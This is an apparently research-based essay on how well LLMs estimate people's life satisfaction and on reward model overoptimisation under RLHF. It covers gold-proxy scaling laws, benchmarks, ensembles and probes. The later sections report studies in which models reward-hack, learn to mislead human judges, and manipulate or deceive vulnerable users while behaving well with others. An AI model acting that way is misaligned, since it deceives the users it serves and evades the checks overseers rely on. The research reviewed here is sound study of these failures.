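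Predictions that vary too little can be sensible guesses about individuals and still give a badly wrong picture of a population. Suppose life satisfaction follows a bell curve around 7. If its standard deviation is 2.2, about 13 percent of people score 4 or lower. If it is 0.9, roughly the spread of GPT's and Claude's predictions, only about 0.3 percent do, so a count of dissatisfied people based on those predictions would miss nearly all of them.

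Poorer people's answers vary more than richer people's, and Powdthavee mainly wanted to know whether the models' predictions at least followed this pattern. He divided each income group's spread by the average spread from the same source (people's answers or a model's predictions) and compared the results. In the lowest group, people's answers varied 45 percent more than average and Claude's predictions 58 percent more. In the seventh of the ten groups, they varied 15 and 17 percent less than average. The match was worse in the top group, where Claude's predictions varied 22 percent more than average and people's answers about the average amount. No model reproduced the pattern exactly, but all six got its general shape.

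The pattern in Claude's predictions hardly changed when Powdthavee removed income from 2,000 profiles, presumably because education, occupation and material hardship carry much of the same information. He suggests that such predictions could show researchers where satisfaction varies most, and so where a human survey is most needed. They are a poor guide to how many people are badly off, because the models often got this wrong.

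Powdthavee studied distributions rather than individual errors, so it remains unclear whether newer LLMs predict a person's life satisfaction as accurately as regression does. They may have improved on income. The older LLMs understated its effect on satisfaction, while all six newer ones slightly overstated how much satisfaction rises with income (0.24 to 0.28 points per income step, against 0.22 in people's own reports). But the older result holds other characteristics constant and the newer one doesn't, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

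Powdthavee left Iraq out of his main country comparison because many Iraqi respondents had nearly identical scores for income and life satisfaction, which looks more like a fault in the data than a real pattern. Iraq is also one of the countries whose low satisfaction the older LLMs failed to predict, and faulty survey data may explain some of that apparent failure.

### Choosing between lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested choices instead of ratings. They wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, friendships, hobbies and death, and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the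 same pairs before the researchers published any results, so it can't have been repeating them from its training data.

Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 percent of the time when it answered at once, a correlation of 0.33, and about 68 percent when it reasoned first, a correlation of 0.36. GPT-5.4's choice is therefore a better predictor of which life a random American will choose than another American's choice is.

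As with the LLM judges that matched annotators better than the annotators matched each other, GPT-5.4 has the advantage of being less noisy. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people choose at random about 30 percent of the time and otherwise follow their real preference. They also estimate that on average 80 percent of people share the majority's preference about a pair and 20 percent don't. GPT-5.4, when it reasons, chooses at random about 6 percent of the time. If it otherwise always picked the life that most people prefer, its correlation with a random person would be

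$$0.70 \times 0.94 \times (0.80 - 0.20) \approx 0.39$$

The actual figure of 0.36 is close to that. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in about 92 percent of pairs, though the margin of error is wide.

They also estimated how much income people would give up for other things. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its values for the 28 basic stories were close to people's. Relative to income, it valued a longer life about 45 percent more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 30 percent less, though these differences could be due to chance. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it predicted choices better but matched people's trade-offs less well, valuing a longer life more than twice as highly as they did. The order of the stories affected its immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction, so the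 analysis had to correct for it.

Giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children did not improve its predictions much, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about matters such as money, risk and longevity. So the study is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can estimate what most Americans would choose, but little evidence that it can predict what a particular American wants.

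Model size probably matters. GPT-4o mini, one of the two best LLMs in the 64-country study, did worse than GPT-5.4 on the life stories.

### Estimates from people's own words

A person's own account of their life might be a better basis for an estimate than a survey profile, which leaves out most of what makes one life different from another. *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being* reports three studies in which participants answered open questions about their life satisfaction and autonomy and filled in standard questionnaires. GPT-4's estimates from the open answers correlated at 0.75 with questionnaire scores for life satisfaction, but only at 0.49 for autonomy. BERT, an older language model, did worse on both.

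The participants had written about the same thing the questionnaire measured, so GPT-4 was in effect turning a self-report in words into a number. This could let surveys use open questions. Estimating wellbeing from something people said for another reason is much harder.

*Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) tested twelve LLMs on transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about a typical day in the Covid lockdown. The models estimated each speaker's score on Ryff's scales, a questionnaire about purpose, personal growth, relationships and other parts of living well. The best correlation with speakers' own scores was 0.44. Most of the models also scored people far too low. The speakers averaged 92 on a scale from 18 to 126, while one model's estimates averaged 54.

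The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.8, but only after leaving out the recordings that the model had predicted worst. This would raise the correlation for any method. If two unrelated sets of scores follow bell curves with the same average and spread, keeping only the three quarters of pairs that agree best raises the correlation from zero to about 0.46. A correlation that starts at 0.44 rises to about 0.75. Loweimi and colleagues argue that many of the discarded recordings contain too few words for the model to use, which may be true. To show it, they would have to choose which recordings to discard by length, before looking at the errors.

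With enough text, researchers can estimate averages for places instead of scores for people. In *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), researchers used a fine-tuned LLM to label 2.6 billion social media posts for life satisfaction and for happiness, then averaged the labels by American county. They measured the two separately because one post can express both disappointment with life and enjoyment of an evening with friends. Averaging over so many posts removes nearly all the random error in the labels, but it can't correct for who posts or what they choose to share, so the county averages need checking against surveys of residents.

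### Why the verdicts differ

Suppose four people rate their lives at 4, 6, 8 and 10, and three methods try to predict their answers.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, in the same order | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Average (people: 7) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Spread | None | Exactly right | Exactly right |
| Average error | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Order of people | No information | Reversed | Exactly right |

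Which of these methods is most valid depends on how the estimates will be used. Method A is enough for a government that wants only the national average. Method B reproduces the whole distribution of life satisfaction, but a government that used it to decide who most needs help would choose the happiest person. Method C correctly identifies the person most in need but underestimates everyone's life satisfaction.

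*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared four LLMs on a European survey about attitudes to AI. Claude had the lowest error for individual respondents, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark that draws partly on the World Values Survey, makes the related point that a poor simulation can still score well on a single measure of similarity.

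In the life-story study, GPT-5.4 instead predicted which of two lives an American would prefer, which didn't require estimating a number or the average in Ethiopia. It could also do well by predicting the majority view, because every respondent faced choices of the same kind. In the 64-country study, a model that predicted only the typical answer would have been no better than Method A.

The comparison with another person is also an easy test. In the 64-country study, the LLMs failed to beat regression fitted to thousands of people's answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues did not train a model on their respondents' choices, and such a model might well have predicted those choices better than GPT-5.4 did. A study by Kim and Lee, cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), suggests how much such data can help. They fine-tuned a language model on a long-running American survey, and it predicted people's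 missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey.

For group averages, a small survey can correct an LLM's errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) recommends this kind of statistical calibration for experiments, in preference to replacing the participants with LLMs. The simplest version for a survey is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction for everyone} + \text{average of (answer} - \text{prediction) among those surveyed}$$

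Suppose an LLM predicts an average of 6.8 for a region, and 500 randomly chosen residents report scores that are on average 0.9 points below what the LLM predicted for them. The corrected estimate is 5.9. Estimates corrected this way are right on average however biased the LLM is, as long as the residents are a random sample. Good predictions also reduce the number of people the survey needs, but not by much. Predictions that have the right scale and a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers reduce it by about a quarter.

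### The ceiling set by noise

All these comparisons treat the survey answer as the truth. But if the same person answers the same question twice, a few weeks apart, the two answers often differ. The correlation between them is the question's test-retest reliability. Random variation of this kind weakens the correlation between an estimate and the answers, even if the estimate is excellent:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of answers} \times \text{reliability of estimate}}$$

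If the answers have a reliability of 0.7 and the estimate has a reliability of 0.9, the highest observable correlation between them is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.9}$, or about 0.79. GPT-4's correlation of 0.75 for life satisfaction would then be close to this maximum, and the 0.44 from lockdown recordings would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.56.

That correction can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. It assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but someone who writes about their life and fills in a questionnaire on the same day may be in a low mood for both. The shared mood raises the correlation without making the text a better guide to how their life is going in general. Standard questionnaires with several items also tend to be more reliable than a single question, which raises the ceiling on the correlation an estimate can reach and leaves more room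 for improvement. Some of the difference between a person's two answers may also reflect a real change, such as losing a job in the weeks between. Researchers who treat all of it as noise will set the ceiling too low.

Noise also sets a minimum for the average error. The table compares the 64-country results with two rough calculations, which assume that answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.2 and have a reliability of 0.7.

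| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Knowing each person's underlying satisfaction exactly | About 1.0 |
| Regression | 1.37 |
| Four LLMs | 1.57 to 1.80 |
| Giving everyone the average score | About 1.8 |

On these assumptions, the regression achieved about half of the possible improvement over a constant guess, and the best LLMs achieved about a quarter. The worst LLMs did no better than a constant guess, though a model that ranked people well but scored them all too high or too low would do equally badly on this measure.

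On the life stories, GPT-5.4 scored 0.36, close to the maximum of 0.39 for a model given only the majority's preferences. A model with the same noise that was given each person's own preferences could reach about 0.65. Most of the remaining room for improvement is therefore in predicting how people differ from one another, and the extra personal details didn't help with that.

### Whether a 7 means the same to everyone

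Averaging over enough people cancels out noise, but it may not cancel out differences in how people use the scale. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) separate three doubts about survey scales: whether the question measures the right thing, whether people's answers are comparable, and whether the steps between numbers are equal.

The second doubt is that people may use the scale differently, with one person calling an ordinary good life a 9 and another calling the same life a 7. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measured such differences by asking about 3,350 online workers calibration questions that should have the same answer for everybody, so that gaps between their ratings give evidence of how each person uses the scale. The differences were substantial and varied with demographic characteristics,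 so they could distort comparisons between groups as well as between individuals. The paper proposes statistical corrections rather than abandoning the data.

Some people use only a few points on the scale, such as the middle and the ends. Barrington Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. If less educated people more often round an 8 up to a 10, for example, a survey will understate the benefits of education. Barrington Leigh argues that correcting for this habit helps explain why education seems to do so little for life satisfaction. The LLMs' apparent error about education may therefore be partly due to bias in the survey. The models would still have been wrong about the answers people gave, which they were asked to predict.

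Comparisons between nations add differences of language and custom. Open Forum's *Quantifying 'life satisfaction'* (2025) summarises a study by Viren Swami and colleagues of 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. They found that a common five-question scale generally measures the same thing across languages, ages and genders. It was not fully comparable between nations, and they advise caution with such comparisons. So when an LLM predicts too little satisfaction in Mexico, some of the error could come from Mexicans giving higher ratings for the same level of satisfaction. Such differences in scale use are unlikely to explain a three-point range between countries, but nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much they explain.

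A person's own use of the scale can also change. Someone who becomes disabled may report much lower satisfaction at first, then return to nearly the old score some years later. They may have adapted by finding new friends and interests, or they may have lowered their standards, so that they now give a 7 to a life they would once have rated a 5. The new 7 might be accurate in both cases if wellbeing is a matter of how people judge their own lives, but not under an objective list theory. A model trained on such answers will estimate that the disability does little lasting harm, whichever explanation is right.

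Kaiser and Lepinteur focus on the third doubt. An average error counts the distance from 2 to 4 as equal to the distance from 7 to 9, although the first might be a far bigger change in somebody's life. Earlier critics had shown that researchers could reverse almost any finding by stretching some steps of the scale and shrinking others. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked how much stretching is realistic. In their experiments, most people used the scale in nearly equal steps. They then reanalysed 73 published economics papers on wellbeing and found that plausible stretching could reverse the direction of about 25 percent of the results, compared with about 60 percent if any stretching was allowed.

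Precisely estimated results and those from natural experiments held up best. The relative sizes of effects were fragile, even for unemployment and income, where the directions were fairly secure. The 64-country study's claim that LLMs give too much weight to one characteristic and too little to another depends on relative sizes, so it is much less secure than the finding that people with better health are more satisfied.

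The Happier Lives Institute, which has studied whether one person's 6 out of 10 equals another's, attributes the doubts largely to a lack of research on how people arrive at their answers. Defenders of the surveys can also point out that life satisfaction correlates with financial security and stable relationships in many countries, which would be odd if the scores meant little. This supports using the surveys to compare large groups, but it doesn't mean that one person's score of 7 is precise enough to show that a chatbot has misjudged them.

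### Choices that people don't expect to make them happiest

The life-story study validates estimates of which life people would choose, which may not be the life that would be better for them. In Benjamin and colleagues' study of hypothetical dilemmas, choice and predicted happiness usually agreed, and many of the disagreements could have been due to carelessness. If so, those disagreements should go in both directions about equally often.

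Students did not always choose the option they expected to make them happier. In a choice between more sleep and a higher salary, 23 percent expected to be happier with the sleep but would choose the money, and only 1 percent did the opposite. In a choice between following an interest and a more practical career, 35 percent expected the interest to make them happier but would choose the career, and 3 percent did the opposite. The researchers also included a choice between an apple and an orange, where they expected only enjoyment to matter. In that case, expected happiness and choice differed in only 5 percent of answers, with no clear direction. The researchers surveyed 230 of the students twice to correct for noise, and the systematic differences remained.

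A model that correctly predicted every student's career choice would therefore be wrong in 38 percent of cases about which option the student expected to make them happier, and more data on choices would not fix this.

Benjamin and colleagues also found that people's choices matched their answers about life satisfaction more closely than their answers about feeling happy. Among the Denver patients, choices and life satisfaction disagreed in only 11 percent of answers. So a developer who has to infer wellbeing from choices can estimate life satisfaction more reliably than how people feel during the week.

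Economists have often treated choices that fail to maximise happiness as mistakes. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes how Benjamin and his colleagues came to doubt this, because even well-informed people put other things ahead of happiness. A student who picks a practical career might be considering their family's happiness or their social status, both of which helped explain choices in the study. They might also be overestimating how much the salary will benefit them. Researchers would have to ask the student's reasons, then ask again some years into the career, to distinguish these cases.

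## Experiments that optimise an estimate and watch the target

Comparisons with ratings and surveys test an estimate on conversations and lives that already exist. To find out what happens when a developer optimises the estimate, researchers have to optimise it themselves. They train a model to raise the estimate, or use the estimate to pick replies, and periodically measure the target with a method that the optimisation doesn't use. The target usually improves at first. If it later gets worse while the estimate keeps rising, they have overoptimised the estimate.

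Running this experiment with people is expensive because each stage of training produces new replies that need thousands of new ratings. Most researchers therefore use another model's ratings instead of people's.

### The gold model and its proxies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to mark the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90 percent of these labels. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

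They measured the pressure on the chatbot by the KL divergence between its new behaviour and its original behaviour. For each reply, this takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to write it than the original was, then averages over the replies that the new model writes:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{\text{replies } y} \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

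Suppose a chatbot used to apologise in 10 percent of its replies, now does so in 50 percent, and is otherwise the same. The divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which doesn't depend on the replies.

The results were simplest when they plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was

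$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score climbs at the start and $\beta$ is how strongly it bends down. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it looks like this:

| $d$ | Replies to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.0 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, picking the best of 22,000 replies gives the user no better a reply than picking the best of six. A developer who watched only the proxy's score would see it rise with every row of the table.

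Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it held. For reinforcement learning the best fit was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

which bends down more gently. Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

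Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold scores the chatbot could reach, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger chatbots gained less from the training because they were already better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Normally distributed noise alone would not make gold scores fall after the peak, so the researchers think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the proxy had learned from.

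### Later versions of the curve

The chatbots in that experiment were GPT-3 models. Some developers now skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly, making it more likely to write the answers people chose and less likely to write the ones they rejected. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods overoptimise too. The researchers used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length, a well-known weakness of reward models, didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

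The original experiment left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for an idealised case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $K$ is the divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The intuition for the part about data is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. They can at most identify the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

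The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain did rise roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. If that curve continued, repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and on that curve the total would be 150 million. Both totals are far more than anyone is likely to collect from people.

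Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding questions. The smallest dataset had 300 comparisons on each of two questions, and the largest had 300 on each of 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of questions rather than the number of comparisons, and a developer with a fixed budget would want to know how much. The researchers also picked or reweighted answers that a model had already written, rather than training a chatbot with reinforcement learning.

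### When the people giving approval make mistakes

These experiments treat the gold model as right by definition, so they can only measure the gap between a proxy and the labeller of its training data. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The hand would have scored well against a gold standard based on those human labels.

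Real people get tired, like being agreed with and can be wrong about whether an answer is correct. A gold model may have weaknesses too, but not necessarily the same ones. A person may also regret following some advice a week later, which a gold model can't do. The experiments are good evidence that the target score eventually falls as the estimate is optimised, but they don't show when this would happen with real users.

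In 2024 two groups of researchers studied the second gap directly. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues used human-feedback methods to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Training on human approval had made it a worse measure of correctness.

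In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to this, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked the trained chatbot on 100 random users would have a 13 percent chance of including no vulnerable ones, and otherwise would probably see one or two odd conversations.

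These models are now old, and language models played the users in the second experiment. Simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real ones, which might make them easier to manipulate. Still, later work has found similar results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. A 7.5 percent rise in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to be truthful. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

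Approval is still a useful signal. Most chatbots trained on human preferences are more helpful than the raw models they started from. But approval works best when people can tell whether an answer is good, and they often can't when the question is about their own long-term interests.

### Predicting the result from a cheaper test

Training a chatbot with every candidate reward model and asking people about the results would be too expensive to do routinely. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy instead, which is the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way as people or some other reference did. The best-known public test is RewardBench. Several groups have studied whether a reward model that scores well on such tests also produces a better chatbot.

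Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, came closest to the full experiment with real people. They trained nine copies of the same small chatbot, each with a different well-regarded reward model, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, the best copy scored 1216 and the untrained original 1178, so the best copy would win about 55 percent of direct comparisons. Four copies scored slightly below the original, but by less than the margin of error. The copy trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

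Among these top reward models, the ones with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce *worse* chatbots. The researchers built a new test from real users' votes and from questions with checkable answers, and its best measures had a correlation of 0.77 with the final results. I'd like to

 see the experiment repeated with more reward models, because with only nine, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's score in its weakest areas predicted the outcome better than its average score did, perhaps because training finds and exploits any area where the reward model is weak.

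Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got more data by going back to gold models. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its results in best-of-n sampling. The correlation was only 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and proxies with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results.

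The choice of test answers also mattered. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted results best when the test paired middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, pairing very good answers with middling ones worked better, presumably because PPO optimises more strongly and soon stops producing poor answers. Similarly, if a satisfaction estimate is tested mainly on obvious failures, its accuracy could be a poor predictor of training results, since a chatbot in training would soon stop making those failures.

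### What the newer tests changed

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 designs for a test, using 14 reward models and maths problems, where the target is simply a correct answer. They first measured how badly each reward model overoptimised:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{area between the proxy's curve and the true curve}}{\text{area under the true curve}}$$

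In the invented example above, if the proxy's score rises by one point for each unit of $d$, then $\gamma$ is 0.5 for a developer who stops at $d = 2$ and 1 for a developer who continues to $d = 3$. Measuring $\gamma$ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model runs, so the researchers looked for a test that could predict it with less computation.

RewardBench tests maths by pairing a solution written by a person with a wrong one from a raw version of GPT-4. This design predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass based on style. Comparing three correct and three incorrect solutions from various models was far more predictive.

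Other researchers have since found similar improvements. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train chatbots in several languages and compared an existing multilingual test with a new one, CARE. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons, and counted a verdict as correct only if the reasons were also sound. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the differences in outcome that each test accounts for.

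| Study | Outcome | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Users' votes | Negative relationship | 0.59 |
| Kim and colleagues | Overoptimisation in maths | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Ratings of multilingual chatbots | Below 0.1 | Above 0.6 |
| *R-Align* | Results after training | Low | 0.90 |

The newer figures are probably somewhat inflated, because researchers who try 16 designs on 14 reward models will find one that fits those 14 especially well. Kim and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when a design that tracked $\gamma$ almost perfectly was worse at predicting PPO results (0.74) than another design (0.83). Only the first row of the table uses real people's votes as the outcome. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) extends the approach to individual users' preferences, and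 its scores also correlate better with results after optimisation than those of earlier tests.

Even a good test can't rank reward models for every developer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on a harder set of questions, mostly from real users, and then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers on other tasks. The test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on those tasks. When 17 of the reward models were used to train a chatbot with PPO, the test scores were mainly useful for identifying the bad ones. Any decent reward model raised the chatbot from 54 to about 60 points, as long as it came from the same family of models as the chatbot and had learned from similar questions. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different family, and training on them often brought no improvement.

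*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers in the right order, but training also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Suppose a reward model gives gibberish a very low score and gives all sensible answers nearly identical scores, in exactly the right order. It has perfect accuracy, but a chatbot that never writes gibberish will learn almost nothing from it. The researchers proved that the minimum training time grows in inverse proportion to the cube root of the scores' variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer. Since the variance depends on which answers the chatbot tends to write, the same reward model can train one chatbot well and another poorly.

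Developers can use published agreement figures to rule out bad estimates of satisfaction or wellbeing, but they need to run a trial with their own chatbot to choose between good ones.

### Ensembles

One remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. The developer can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so that an answer can't score well by exploiting the errors of just one model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a gold model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, including with a quarter of the labels wrong. Using several models practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved the final result by up to 70 percent. With PPO it always helped, but eliminating overoptimisation also required a small penalty for diverging from the original model.

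Those effects are large, though the experiment was well suited to ensembles. Reward models that differ only in their random starting points make different random mistakes, which an ensemble can catch. But if the labels themselves favour flattery, every member learns to favour it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the members often shared the same errors. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately, which is much more expensive.

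### Limits on divergence

Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for divergence helped no more than stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the chatbot's proxy score but didn't change its gold score. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Stopping early still helps a lot if the developer knows when to stop. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, that means roughly ten times as many candidate replies for ten times as much data. The rule doesn't give the right starting level, so a developer would have to find it by measuring the target.

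*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy. It also notes that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. Its example is training for long chains of reasoning, where developers can often check the answers, so the example is weaker evidence about rewards that estimate what people want.

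A limit on average divergence also gives little protection to small groups. Suppose a chatbot behaves exactly as before with 98 percent of users but changes drastically with the other 2 percent, for whom the divergence is 5. The average divergence is only 0.1, which most limits would allow.

### Fresh labels and audits

A third option is to collect new labels as the chatbot changes, so that the reward model learns about the chatbot's current answers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. A chatbot trained on it could keep getting high scores for apologising as long as the reward model stayed the same. The paper proposes updating the reward model during training with information from the chatbot's internal states.

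Gao and colleagues worked out what fresh labels should achieve if each of $k$ rounds follows the same curve as the first. The final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the score from a single round of reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.4. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise it to about 3.2. The researchers did not test this prediction, and expected it to fail once the rounds became very short.

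Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, but so did the gains. Starting each round from the original chatbot was the most reliable approach. Chatbots that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so it matters to collect new labels before the chatbot has gone far wrong.

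New labels help only if they are better than the signal that caused the problem. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using an LLM judge to filter out bad conversations. This helped in some cases, but in others the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) borrows a remedy from economics. It treats any proxy reward that the gold score doesn't support as "rent", like the profit a firm makes by exploiting its regulator, and penalises the chatbot when an audit finds rent. Audits can focus on answers that different proxies score differently. The paper finds that frequent audits reduce rent.

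Auditing is probably the most promising remedy for wellbeing, because an audit could use a measure that is too slow or expensive to train on, such as a follow-up survey. The difficulty is the number of audits. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* checked the gold score on 10 percent of its training samples, or about 31,000 checks over 600 steps. A gold model can easily score that many answers, but a developer would have to wait weeks for 31,000 users to report how they were doing, and by then the chatbot would have changed.

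## Evidence from inside the models

Follow-up surveys are slow, so a developer might hope to find an estimate of the user's state inside the chatbot itself. A model that softens its tone for an upset user presumably represents something about that user, even if its reply doesn't mention it. Researchers can look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can also search for the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest. This work has shown a good deal about what models infer about people, but much less about whether those inferences are correct.

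### Training a probe

To look for an estimate of sadness, a researcher collects conversations labelled "sad" or "not sad", runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last word fragment. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this gives a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers per conversation. The probe is a set of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that turn the list into a probability:

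$$P(\text{sad}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations held out from training.

Suppose the list had only two numbers and training produced weights of 2 and −1 with no offset. A conversation with activations of 1 and 0.5 would score 1.5, and the probe would give it an 82 percent chance of being sad.

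A probe's high score on held-out conversations shows that the activations predict the labels, but the words alone might predict them just as well. In an early study of internal user models, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat, and built a dashboard where users could see and change these inferences. The probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, and it was 92 to 98 percent accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represented its users.

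Garg proposes reporting how much of the available improvement a probe achieves:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

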